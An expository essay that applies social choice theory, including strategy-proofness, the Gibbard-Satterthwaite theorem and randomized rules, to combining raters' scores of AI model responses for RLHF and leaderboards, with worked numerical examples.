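# Ratings, rankings and strategic raters in the scoring of AI model responses

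## What does it mean to combine ratings so that no rater gains by misreporting?

Developers of AI language models have to judge which of a model's responses are good, and many requests have no answer key. So they ask raters, who may be people or other AI models acting as judges, to read one or more responses to a prompt and report an opinion of them. Raters disagree, and someone has to combine their reports into one result. That result may serve to evaluate the model, as when a public leaderboard ranks competing models by the scores of their responses. It may also serve to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare pairs of responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model toward the responses they prefer.

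Social choice theory studies how to combine voters' opinions about candidates into one decision. Most of it also applies to scoring AI responses, with raters as the voters and responses as the candidates. One of its central problems is that a rater who cares about the result may get one she prefers by misreporting her opinion. Some rules give no rater a reason to misreport, but it is hard to find one that still uses much of what the raters think.

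### Raters, rules and outcomes

Each rater has a true opinion of the same fixed set of responses to one prompt and submits a report, which may not match that opinion. A rule that the raters know in advance turns the reports into an outcome. Whether a rater can gain by misreporting depends on the rule and on the kind of outcome, which determines what there is to gain.

In the simplest case, a developer collects several draft responses, asks the raters to evaluate them, and keeps one. The outcome is that one response, so a rater can care only about which response is chosen.

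Given a prompt, a trained model draws its response from a probability distribution, and training shifts the probabilities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the product of RLHF as a policy, which assigns to each situation a distribution over possible actions. A rater who wants to influence a policy has to compare gambles. For example, she has to decide whether a 60% chance of her favourite response and a 40% chance of the worst is better than her second choice for certain.

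The outcome can also be a published number for each response, such as an average score out of 10. A rater may think that a response deserves a 7 and want the published score to be as close to 7 as possible, whether or not the response beats its rivals. This aim changes which rules ensure that no rater gains by misreporting. A similar question arises in training, where Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers want to influence the final policy, not just the algorithm's estimate of their preferences.

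### An example with three raters

Three raters score responses A, B and C from 0 to 10. Each gives 10 to the best of the three and 0 to the worst. Suppose that these are their true opinions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The last three rows show the results of applying three rules to the same ratings. Range voting, also called score voting, picks the response with the highest total, which is also the one with the highest mean. B wins, 16 to 15. The Borda count uses only the order in which each rater ranks the responses. With three responses, it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, and A wins with 4 points. The median rule picks the response with the highest middle rating, which is B.

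So the choice of rule matters even when every rater is honest. Two of the three raters put A above B, but B has the higher total because rater 2 prefers B by 8 points, while raters 1 and 3 prefer A by 4 and 3 points, or 7 combined.

This can happen only with three or more responses. With two, every rater on this scale gives one response 10 and the other 0, so her ratings show only which one she prefers. A majority vote then picks the response with the highest total, and no rater can gain by voting for the one she likes less, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) note in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*.

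Suppose rater 1, who prefers A, now reports 4 for B instead of 6. The totals become 15 for A, 14 for B and 10 for C, so A wins. Rater 1 gets a response she values at 10 instead of one she values at 6. Her reported ranking is still A, B, C, and she has only exaggerated how much better A is than B.

The same thing happens with more raters and a coarser scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a case with five voters and grades from 0 to 4, in which one voter raises her favourite from 3 to 4 and lowers a rival from 2 to 1. The means of the two candidates, 2.4 and 2.6, change places, and her favourite wins. Taking the median is no cure when raters care about the winner. In the table above, rater 1 can lower B to 2, which brings B's median down to 2 and lets A win with a median of 3. (Raters who care about the published number are another matter, and there the median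 does much better.)

### What a rating contains

Ordinal information is the order in which a rater ranks the responses. Cardinal information also includes how much better she finds one response than another. A score of 6 for response B looks like cardinal information, but it is unclear what the 6 means.

The standard answer uses the utilities defined by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which are numbers whose expected values rank lotteries in a person's order of preference. If rater 1's 10, 6 and 0 are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, then B for certain is worth as much to her as a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. For rater 2, whose middle response is A, the lottery worth as much as A for certain gives only a 20% chance of the favourite.

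Multiplying all of a rater's utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change how she ranks lotteries. Rater 2's utilities of 2, 10 and 0 therefore represent the same preferences as 1, 5 and 0, but they produce different totals. If the table used 1, 5 and 0, A would win with 14 points to B's 11.

This is the problem of comparability between raters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out how much comparability different rules need. Adding raters' numbers requires a common unit, meaning it must make sense to say that rater 2's gain from having B instead of A is twice rater 1's loss. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding a constant to all of one rater's numbers changes every response's total equally. Utilities that order lotteries don't supply the common unit by themselves, because each describes only one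 person's choices.

A rating scale gets its unit by convention. In the example, each rater's best response gets 10 and each rater's worst gets 0. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen adopt the same convention on a scale from 0 to 1. They admit that it is arguably ad hoc, but point out that asking people to score from 0 to 1 means nothing without some instruction on what the ends of the scale stand for. I think that is right, but the convention hides how large a rater thinks the differences between responses are. A rater who finds all three responses nearly equal and a rater who finds one of them dangerous both use the full ten points.

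Because the convention fixes the ends, it also reduces each rater's strength of preference among three responses to a single number, the position of the middle response. The three raters' numbers are 6, 2 and 3. Rater 1 exaggerated by changing her 6 to a 4.

A rule is ordinal if it gives the same outcome for any two sets of reports that contain the same rankings. Unlike totals and medians, the Borda count is ordinal. In *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) distinguish ordinality from a much weaker condition, which requires a rule to ignore only changes in the zero point and unit of a rater's scale. A rule that meets the weaker condition can still give a different outcome when rater 1's rating of the middle response changes from 6 to 4.

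### Strategy-proofness and a weaker standard

A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write u for a rater's true utilities, v for any other report she could submit, w for the reports of everyone else, and f for the rule. Strategy-proofness requires

u(f(u, w)) ≥ u(f(v, w))

for every rater and for every u, v and w. Where the outcome is a lottery, u(f(u, w)) is the expected utility of that lottery. Some of the literature calls such rules truthful or nonmanipulable, and the words mean the same here.

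The condition must hold for "every w", so a single set of reports at which one rater could gain disqualifies a rule. The three-rater example therefore disqualifies choosing by totals. Exaggerating doesn't always help, though. Suppose that rater 2 had reported 0, 6, 10 for A, B and C, and rater 3 had reported 0, 9, 10. If rater 1 is honest, B wins with 21 points against 20 for C. If she lowers B to 4, B drops to 19 and C wins, which is the worst result for her. She gains 4 by lowering B in the original situation and loses 6 in this one. If she thinks that one of the two must hold, lowering B to 4 beats honesty only when she gives the original situation a probability above 60%.

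Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that telling the truth be each rater's best choice on average, given her beliefs about the others and assuming they tell the truth. More rules meet this weaker condition, but the designer needs to know roughly what the raters believe, and a rater who learns what the others have reported may then gain by misreporting.

Whether a rule can use strength of preference and still keep raters honest depends on which of the two standards it must meet. The economist Semin Kim finds that, when the alternatives look alike before anyone reports, there is a Bayesian incentive compatible rule that uses this cardinal information and achieves higher total utility than any ordinal rule.

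### Who has a reason to misreport?

All of this assumes that raters care about the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers could systematically misreport to amplify particular biases and spread narratives that suit their views, but they give no evidence of how often this happens. Others with a stake include a developer who can vote on a leaderboard where its own model competes, a company whose products the responses discuss, and users who want a model to lean their way politically. When the rater is an AI judge, whoever chose or instructed it may have a stake.

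A paid labeler who earns the same whichever response wins and never uses the model has nothing to gain from lowering her rating of B from 6 to 4. She may still rate badly because she is hurried or has misread the instructions, but a strategy-proof rule doesn't prevent those errors.

Even a rater who could gain by misreporting may not do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of strategy-proofness argue that voters usually lack the detailed knowledge of other ballots and the computing power they would need to find the best false ballot. The point about knowledge applies well to ratings, since rater 1 had to know that the race between A and B was close. The point about computing power applies less well, because a rater can mark down the strongest rival on a hunch, without any computation.

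### The argument for converting ratings to rankings

Rater 1 gained by misstating how strongly she preferred A while reporting her true ranking. This suggests a remedy, and a short argument for it:

1. Strategy-proof rules can use only rankings.
2. Therefore, ratings should be converted to rankings before anyone combines them.

The claim that a rule must ignore strength of preference if it is to keep raters honest has respectable support. Ehlers and colleagues start from the informal idea that the more a rule uses information about preferences, the more people can manipulate it, and they present their theorems as a foundation for ordinal rules, which use only rankings. Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, a paper on assigning objects to people by lottery, describe the claim as a conjecture. They consider it clearly true when the outcome is deterministic but less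 straightforward when the outcome is a lottery. This doubt matters for AI because a trained model produces a distribution over responses.

Even if every strategy-proof rule used only rankings, the second step would not follow, because some rules that use only rankings are not strategy-proof. The Borda count is one example. On honest reports it picks A, which is worth 2 to rater 2. If rater 2 reports the order B, C, A instead of B, A, C, all three responses tie with 3 points. If the rule then breaks the tie at random, rater 2's expected utility doubles to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example without ties, with fifteen voters and four alternatives. One voter turns a 52 to 51 defeat for her second choice into a 52 to 51 victory by moving it to the top of her ballot and the leader to the bottom.

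Converting the ratings to rankings stops rater 1's exaggeration from having any effect, since her ranking is the same whether she gives B a 6 or a 4. But under the Borda count, honest reports elect A, the response rater 1 could otherwise have obtained only by exaggerating. The conversion discards the 8 points by which rater 2 preferred B, even when everyone reports honestly.

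## Can a rule that picks one response use how strongly raters prefer it?

A strategy-proof rule that picks its winner without using chance can't take into account how strongly raters prefer a response. Ehlers and colleagues give a short proof in a footnote.

### The proof

Suppose the reports of all raters but one are fixed, and the remaining rater could send either of two reports, u and v, which contain the same ranking but lead to different winners, X and Y respectively. The ranking has no ties, so either X or Y is higher. If X is higher, a rater whose true utilities are v gets a better winner by reporting u. If Y is higher, a rater whose true utilities are u gets a better winner by reporting v. Either way, a rater could gain by misreporting, so a strategy-proof rule must pick the same winner for u and v.

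To extend this to a whole panel, change one report at a time. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ contain the same rankings as v₁, v₂ and v₃, then

f(u₁, u₂, u₃) = f(v₁, u₂, u₃) = f(v₁, v₂, u₃) = f(v₁, v₂, v₃).

Each step changes one rater's numbers but not her ranking, so the winner stays the same. The rule is therefore ordinal.

The argument applies however the rule processes the scores, whether it standardises them for each rater, drops the highest and lowest, or uses a coarser scale. If changing one rater's scores without changing their ranking of the responses can ever change the winner, some rater can gain by misreporting.

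Picking the response with the highest median fails because rater 1 could make A win by lowering her score for B without changing her ranking. She has to exaggerate more than under range voting, though, because her score for B must drop below 3 instead of below 5.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs strict preferences, meaning that no rater likes two responses equally. Consider a rule that always picks one of rater 1's favourites. When she gives A and B 10 each, it picks A if her rating of C is below 5, and B otherwise. This rule uses strength of preference, and she can't gain by misreporting, because she is happy with either winner. But strength matters here only in a choice to which the rater herself is indifferent. (Equal ratings aren't always a sign of indifference. On a five-point scale, a rater may give two responses a 4 and still prefer one.)

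Chance has to be absent because a ranking doesn't determine which of two lotteries a rater prefers. An even chance of A or C is worth 5 to rater 1, so she prefers B, which she values at 6. A rater with the same ranking who values B at 4 instead would prefer the gamble.

Payments cause a similar difficulty. If the rule also charged raters for changing the winner, each outcome would be a response and a sum of money, and two raters with the same ranking of responses could disagree about whether A was worth the charge. Finally, raters must care only about which response wins, not, for example, about the score a response receives.

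The proof makes no assumption about fairness, the number of raters or which rankings they may hold.

### Dasgupta and Maskin's version for large electorates

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) prove a similar theorem in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* and conclude that "cardinal voting rules can't be strategy proof". They too rule out indifference, and they require a rule to be decisive, meaning that it picks a single winner for certain except in rare ties. Their result does not cover exceptional combinations of reports.

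The main difference is the size of the electorate. Dasgupta and Maskin treat voters as a continuum, in which one ballot has no weight, so their definition of strategy-proofness covers groups who misreport together. Their proof starts from two electorates with the same rankings but different strengths of preference and different winners. It turns one into the other by changing reports one group at a time, where each group consists of all voters who share a ranking. At some step the winner changes. The voters who switched at that step agree on which of the two winners is better, so they gain either by giving the new reports when the old ones are true or by giving the old reports when the new ones are true. These groups can be an arbitrarily small share of the electorate.

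The footnote by Ehlers and colleagues fits a panel of three raters better, since it requires no coordination. Dasgupta and Maskin's model is closer to a public leaderboard with very many votes.

They illustrate the theorem with a voter who thinks two candidates deserve an 8 and a 7 but gives them a 10 and a 1 to help the better one. The example works only if honest voters leave part of the scale unused. On the scale used in the three-rater example, an honest rater already gives two responses a 10 and a 0, so she can't exaggerate the gap between them.

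Dasgupta and Maskin also take the theorem to support the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that there is no reliable way to find out how strongly people prefer one option to another. This claim goes further than the theorem, because their requirement of decisiveness excludes rules that use chance, and a rater with no stake in the result may report her strength of preference honestly.

### Manipulating a ranking

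So a deterministic strategy-proof rule has to be ordinal, but the Borda count has already shown that being ordinal isn't enough. These are the points behind rater 2's manipulation of it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (A, B, C) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 (B, A, C) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rater 3 (C, A, B) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total, honest reports | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total if rater 2 reports B, C, A | 3 | 3 | 3 |

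If a random draw breaks the three-way tie, rater 2's expected utility is 4 instead of 2.

Borda told critics who raised this problem, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" Shah quotes the reply in lecture slides for a University of Toronto course.

Voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences when a rule uses only their first choices. Dasgupta and Maskin describe an election in which the candidate with the most first places wins. 40% of voters put Trump first, 35% put Rubio first and 25% put Kasich first. The Kasich voters prefer Rubio to Trump, and can elect Rubio by falsely putting him first.

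A rater can misreport how strongly she prefers one response to another, or she can misreport their order. Converting ratings to rankings prevents only the first. In the three-rater example, it also changes who has a reason to lie. Under range voting, rater 2's favourite already wins, and rater 1 gains by exaggerating. Under the Borda count, rater 1's favourite already wins, and rater 2 gains by misreporting her order.

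### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Satterthwaite (1975), in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, independently proved that essentially no way of combining rankings can prevent both kinds of misreporting. Their theorem concerns a rule that takes a strict ranking from each rater and picks one response without using chance. Raters may hold any ranking, and at least three responses can win, each under some set of reports. If such a rule is strategy-proof, one rater is a dictator, meaning that the rule always picks that rater's favourite among the responses that can win.

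The condition that at least three responses can win excludes some rules that are strategy-proof but of little use, such as one that always picks response A.

This proof assumes for simplicity that every response can win. It begins by showing that the rule is monotonic, meaning that if A wins and one rater then changes her ranking without moving any response from below A to above it, A still wins. If X won instead, and her old ranking puts X above A, a rater who truly holds the old ranking would gain by sending the new one. If her old ranking puts A above X, the new one does too, and a rater who truly holds the new ranking would gain by sending the old one.

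A strategy-proof rule that lets every response win is also unanimous, meaning that a response everyone ranks first always wins. Any response A wins under some set of reports. If every rater then moves A to the top of their ranking, A still wins by monotonicity, however they rearrange the other responses. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) points out that the converse also holds, so a rule is monotonic and unanimous exactly when it is strategy-proof and lets every response win.

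A response also can't win if every rater ranks the same rival above it. If it did, then by monotonicity it would still win after every rater moved the rival to the top, but unanimity would require the rival to win.

The rest of the proof uses decisive groups, as *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) does. A group is decisive if any response that all its members rank first is sure to win, whatever the other raters report. By unanimity, the whole panel is decisive. The aim is to show that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller one. Split a decisive group into two parts, G and H, and give everyone these rankings, with any further responses below:

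| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in G | A | B | C |
| Raters in H | B | C | A |
| All other raters | C | A | B |

C can't win. Everyone in G and H ranks B above C, so if C won, it would still win after they all moved B to the top. But G and H together are decisive, so B would then have to win. Responses other than A, B and C can't win either, because everyone ranks A above them. So the winner must be A or B.

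Suppose that A wins. Then G has secured A's win even though everyone outside G prefers C to A. G can always do this for A. To show this, let G rank A first and C second, and let the others rank C first and A second. A still wins, by monotonicity. Now let the others move A to the bottom, one at a time. C can't become the winner, because the rater who had just moved A would have gained by doing so. No other response can win, because everyone ranks C above it. So A wins even when everyone outside G ranks it last, and by monotonicity it wins whenever G ranks it first. A similar argument, which again needs a third response, extends G's power from A to every other response, so G is decisive.

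If B wins instead, everyone outside H prefers A to B, and the same reasoning shows that H is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single rater, who is the dictator.

A deterministic strategy-proof rule can use only raters' rankings, not how strongly they prefer one response to another. When raters may hold any ranking and at least three responses can win, the rule uses only one rater's favourite and ignores everyone else.

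### Why graded ballots don't escape

Gibbard proved a more general theorem that covers range voting, in which raters submit numbers. A theorem about rankings doesn't clearly apply to range voting, because it isn't obvious which numbers count as honest for someone whose opinion is a ranking.

Gibbard's theorem is about game forms, which give each player a set of possible strategies and specify an outcome for every combination of strategies, without attaching utilities to the outcomes. A strategy can be any kind of ballot, such as a ranking, a list of approved responses or a set of scores out of 10. A strategy is dominant for a player if no other strategy would serve her better, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that if chance plays no part and at least three outcomes are possible, only a game form with a dictator gives every player a dominant strategy whatever her preferences.

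Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the paper, gives the formula that connects game forms to voting by rankings. Let g be the game form, and let σₖ(P) be the strategy that rater k uses when her ranking is P. Then

v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ))

is a rule that turns rankings into a winner. If every σₖ(P) is dominant, v is strategy-proof, because a rater who reports a false ranking to v merely swaps her dominant strategy for another one. The theorem about rankings then implies that v has a dictator.

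Range voting with three responses has no dictator, so some rater must lack a dominant ballot. Rater 1 is an example, whatever grades a, b and c from 0 to 10 she gives A, B and C. With the other raters' original scores, the totals are a + 5, b + 10 and c + 10, so A beats B only if b is below 5. If the others instead rate A, B and C at (0, 6, 10) and (0, 9, 10), the totals are a, b + 15 and c + 20. A can't win, and B beats C only if b is above 5. No ballot gets rater 1 her best possible winner outright in both situations, so she has to guess what the others will do, whichever numbers she regards as honest.

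### Votes between two responses

The theorem doesn't apply when only two responses can win, which is why a majority vote between two responses can be strategy-proof without a dictator. Strength of preference still has no effect, since two raters who slightly prefer A outvote one who strongly prefers B.

Not every rule for choosing between two responses is strategy-proof. For example, if A won exactly when an odd number of raters voted for it, a rater who preferred A could sometimes make it win by voting for B.

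This exception is relevant to AI because labelers often compare two responses at a time. But it covers only a single vote between two responses, and a contest that combines several such votes can have three possible winners. Suppose the three raters vote first between A and C, then between the winner and B. If they are honest, A beats C with the votes of raters 1 and 2, then beats B with the votes of raters 1 and 3. Rater 2, who wants B, can vote for C in the first round instead. C then beats A but loses to B, which raters 1 and 2 prefer. Rater 2 gets a response worth 10 to her instead of one worth 2, although neither vote could be manipulated if it were held alone.

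### Responses on a left-right line

The theorem also assumes that raters may hold any ranking. Suppose instead that the responses differ only in how cautious they are, with B the least cautious, A in the middle and C the most cautious. Each rater has a favourite, and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and the three raters' preferences fit this pattern.

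One strategy-proof rule asks each rater for her favourite and picks the median. The favourites are A, B and C, so the median along the line is A. Rater 2 would like to move the result toward B, but she is already on that side of the median. She can change the result only by claiming to favour C, which makes C win and leaves her worse off. The same holds for any odd number of raters, since a rater on one side of the median can shift it only by reporting a favourite on the other side, which moves the median further from her true favourite.

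This rule counts every rater but does not use their full rankings. Ehlers and colleagues cite a 1983 result by the economist Hervé Moulin that, with single-peaked preferences, only raters' favourite responses can affect the outcome. The rule cannot use strength of preference either, because the short proof holds whichever rankings raters have.

When raters honestly report single-peaked preferences, the median favourite also beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule, which picks this response, is strategy-proof on any set of possible rankings that can't produce a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This assumes that raters can report only rankings from that set. Rater 2's false ranking B, C, A doesn't fit the line, because it puts the middle response last. If she is allowed to submit it anyway,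 it creates a Condorcet cycle.

Dasgupta and Maskin extend majority rule to such cases by drawing the winner at random from the responses in the cycle. They still count the rule as strategy-proof, but they assume that the risk of a worse result deters a voter from misreporting. *Elections and Strategic Voting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, explicitly requires voters to be sufficiently risk-averse. Rater 2 isn't, since she would give up a certain 2 for a random draw that averages 4. A developer who wants to rule out such misreporting should ask raters only for their favourites.

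The earlier version also describes how the Borda count becomes strategy-proof if voters can hold and report only certain rankings. With three candidates, these could be ABC, BCA and CAB. A voter who ranks A first and wants to push B to last place then has to report CAB, which leaves A one point ahead of B, as before. It is hard to think of a prompt for which raters' opinions would be limited in this way.

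A left-right line is more plausible, at least for prompts where raters disagree mainly about one quality, such as caution or length. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a study of more than 1,500 Australian election races between 1993 and 2019. In every race, one candidate beat each rival head to head. But responses often differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and raters who weigh these qualities differently may not place the responses along the same line.

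## Can a rule that picks at random use strength of preference?

A rule that picks the winner by lottery can use how strongly a rater prefers one response to another without giving her a reason to misreport. Two raters with the same ranking can want different lotteries because their preferences differ in strength. If the rule gives each rater the lottery she wants, neither gains by lying, and the result depends on strength of preference as well as ranking.

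Ehlers and colleagues give a simple example with one rater and three responses. The rule has two lotteries to hand out:

| | Favourite | Middle response | Worst | Value to rater 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | 0% | 75% | 25% | 4.5 |
| Gamble | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4 |

The rater gets the safe lottery if her middle response is closer in value to her favourite than to her worst, and the gamble if the reverse is true. Rater 1, who values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, gets the safe lottery, which she prefers. A rater with the same ranking who values B at 4 gets the gamble, which is worth 3.5 to her, while the safe lottery is worth 3. Lying could only switch either rater to the lottery she likes less.

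### A lottery that adjusts to the middle response

This rule responds only to whether the middle response is above or below the halfway point. Ehlers and colleagues also describe a rule that responds to its exact position. Rescale the rater's utilities so that her favourite is worth 1 and her worst response 0, and let t be the value she reports for the middle one. The rule then picks

- her favourite with probability 1/2 − t²/4,
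- the middle response with probability t/2,
- her worst response with probability 1/2 − t/2 + t²/4.

Rater 1's true t is 0.6. These are the lotteries she gets from different reports, with their value to her:

| Reported t | A | B | C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4975 | 0.05 | 0.4525 | 0.5275 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
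| 0.9 | 0.2975 | 0.45 | 0.2525 | 0.5675 |

Honesty is best, and this holds for any t. A rater whose true value is t and who reports s gets an expected utility of

1/2 − s²/4 + ts/2.

An honest report gives her 1/2 + t²/4. The difference is

t²/4 − ts/2 + s²/4 = ((t − s)/2)²,

so any lie costs her the square of half the misstatement. Claiming 0.1 instead of 0.6 is a misstatement of 0.5, and it costs 0.25² = 0.0625.

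Under this rule, when a rater who has reported s raises her report slightly, the middle response becomes more likely. A fraction s of the extra probability comes from her favourite and the rest from her worst response, so the share taken from her favourite grows as her report rises. For each extra point of probability on the middle response, she gains t and loses s, so she wants to raise her report as long as s is below t and to stop when they are equal.

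The computer scientists Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed a quadratic lottery on the same principle. Its probabilities also contain the square of the reported value, so a rater gives up more as the reported value rises.

The penalty for a small lie is tiny. Rater 1 loses only 0.01 here, or a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale, if she lowers B from 6 to 4, the exaggeration that let her win under range voting. That penalty is enough for strategy-proofness, but it would hardly deter a rater who had another motive to lie.

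### Using the lottery with several raters

A developer can extend the rule to a panel by drawing one rater at random and applying the lottery to her ratings. A rater's report then matters only if the rule draws her, and in that case honesty is best. With the three raters of the running example, whose middle responses are worth 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the probabilities are:

| Rater drawn | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
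| Rater 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Rater 2 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Rater 3 | 0.15 | 0.3725 | 0.4775 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.3875 | 0.3925 |

The rule uses every rater's strength of preference, but the most likely winner is C, which has the lowest total and is liked least by two of the three raters. The probability of a rater's worst response is 1/4 + (1 − t)²/4, so it never falls below a quarter. Even if all three raters shared rater 1's opinions, and so all liked C least, C would win 29% of the time and A only 41%.

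The rule therefore violates unanimity, and few developers would accept such a rule.

### Gibbard's theorem on rankings and chance

Chance also makes more strategy-proof rules available when raters submit only rankings. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives three examples that he himself calls unattractive. In the running example, they produce these probabilities:

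| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one rater and take her favourite | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Draw two responses and hold a majority vote between them | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to decide which of these two rules to use | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

When the rule draws two responses, a false ranking can change the result only by making the rater's less preferred response win. If rater 2 repeats her lie from the Borda count and reports B, C, A, C then beats A, and her expected utility falls from about 4.67 to 4.

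Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this type behaves as if it drew one rule from a list with fixed probabilities. Each rule on the list is either what he calls unilateral, meaning it depends on only one rater's ranking, or duple, meaning it always picks from the same two responses. A unilateral rule need not pick the rater's favourite. For example, it could pick each of her top two responses with equal probability.

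Since a ranking doesn't reveal a rater's utilities, Gibbard requires honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits her ranking. If a rater changes her ranking but keeps the same two responses in the top two places, in either order, their combined probability of being picked must therefore stay the same. If it rose, a rater with the old ranking who valued both at nearly 10 and everything else at nearly 0 would gain from submitting the new one. If it fell, a rater with the new ranking and similar values would gain from submitting the old one. The same argument applies to the top three, the top four and so on, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking can move probability only between those two.

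Gibbard then adds an efficiency requirement, that a response can never win if every rater ranks the same rival above it. With at least three responses, a strategy-proof rule that meets this requirement must be a random dictatorship, which draws one rater with fixed probabilities and takes her favourite. The majority vote between two random responses fails the requirement, because the draw can leave out a response that everyone ranks first.

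A stricter condition is that the raters must never all prefer another lottery to the one the rule gives. Only an ordinary dictatorship satisfies both this and strategy-proofness. A random dictatorship can violate the stricter condition. For example, suppose one rater scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 9 and 10. Picking one of the two raters at random, with equal chances, to choose the response gives each rater an expected score of 5, while choosing B for certain gives each 9.

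Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover rules that ask for more than a ranking, and such rules can sometimes achieve results that rules using only rankings can't. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, gives an example with one person and four outcomes, which could be a rater and responses A, B, C and D. Only three rankings are possible. If the rater ranks the responses A, D, B, C, the developer wants the rater to get an even chance of A or D. If the ranking is B, C, A, D, the rater should get an even chance of B or C. If it is A, B, C, D, either lottery is acceptable.

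A rule that uses only rankings must give the same lottery to every rater who ranks the responses A, B, C, D. But a rater who values the responses at 10, 9, 8 and 0 prefers an even chance of B or C, worth 8.5 to her, to an even chance of A or D, worth 5. A rater who values them at 10, 2, 1 and 0 prefers the lottery between A and D, by 5 to 1.5. One of them will therefore send a false ranking. If the developer instead asks raters to choose between the two lotteries, every rater gets an acceptable one and has no reason to lie. Only a rule that uses strength of preference achieves the developer's goal, even though that goal depends only on rankings.

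### How much of a rater's numbers can a lottery use?

Ehlers and colleagues study rules that accept any positive utilities, with no fixed ends to the scale. Their theorems show how little of this information a strategy-proof rule can use under increasingly strong smoothness requirements.

The first theorem assumes only that the rule is strategy-proof. It follows that changing the zero point or unit of a rater's scale does not change the lottery, except at a negligible set of reports. Apart from those exceptions, a rater who reports 10, 6 and 0 must get the same lottery as one who reports 1, 0.6 and 0, given the same reports from the others.

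The proof holds the other raters' reports fixed. Let v be a rater's true utilities, f(v) the lottery she gets by reporting them, and U(v) her expected utility from that lottery. Because she can't gain by lying, U(v) is the highest expected utility that any report could give her. The expected utility of a fixed lottery is a linear function of v, so U is a maximum of linear functions. This makes U convex, meaning that its graph bends only upward. U therefore has a well-defined slope in every direction almost everywhere, and those slopes are the probabilities in f(v). In the quadratic example, an honest rater's expected utility is 1/2 + t²/4, and its slope is t/2, the probability of the middle response.

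Now change her scale. Let u = αv + β, where α is positive and β is added to the utility of every response. Raters with utilities u and v rank all lotteries alike. If they got different lotteries, neither could prefer the other's, so both must be indifferent between the two. It follows that

U(u) = αU(v) + β.

The change of scale multiplies both her utilities and the value of U by α, so U has the same slopes at u and v. These slopes are the probabilities, so f(u) = f(v).

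The exceptions occur where the graph of U has a kink. For the rule with two lotteries, U is the larger of (1 + t)/4, the value of the gamble, and 3t/4, the value of the safe lottery. The two lines cross at t = 0.5, where the rater is indifferent, so the rule can choose between the lotteries by any criterion. At this point, Ehlers and colleagues let the choice depend on the unit, giving a rater the safe lottery only if her ratings of her favourite and worst responses differ by more than 1. Reports of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) then lead to different lotteries, and the rule is still strategy-proof.

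A scale with fixed ends hides how much a rater thinks is at stake. Letting raters use only part of the scale when they think the responses differ little wouldn't solve this, because outside the exceptional cases, a strategy-proof rule can't give less weight to the narrower range. If it did, raters with mild opinions would report the full range.

The second theorem also assumes continuity, meaning that small changes in a rater's utilities cause only small changes in the lottery if her ranking stays the same. Under this assumption, the lottery does not depend on the zero and unit of her utilities for any report, because each exceptional report has unexceptional ones arbitrarily close to it and continuity extends the result to the exception. The quadratic lottery meets this condition and still depends on t.

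The third theorem requires the rule to be uniformly continuous and concludes that it can use only the ranking. Ordinary continuity lets what counts as a "small" change depend on where the rater starts, whereas uniform continuity requires a single standard for all utilities that share a ranking. The quadratic lottery is not uniformly continuous. The reports (10, 6, 0) and (10, 1, 0) lead to different lotteries. Dividing every number by 1,000 gives (0.01, 0.006, 0) and (0.01, 0.001, 0). The rule ignores the unit, so the lotteries are as different as before, but the reports now differ by only 0.005. Dividing by larger numbers brings the reports as close together as we like. Any rule that ignores the unit and responds to strength of preference fails to be uniformly continuous for the same reason.

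The fourth theorem extends the second and third to panels of raters. Its proof works by changing one rater's report at a time, as in the short proof for rules without chance.

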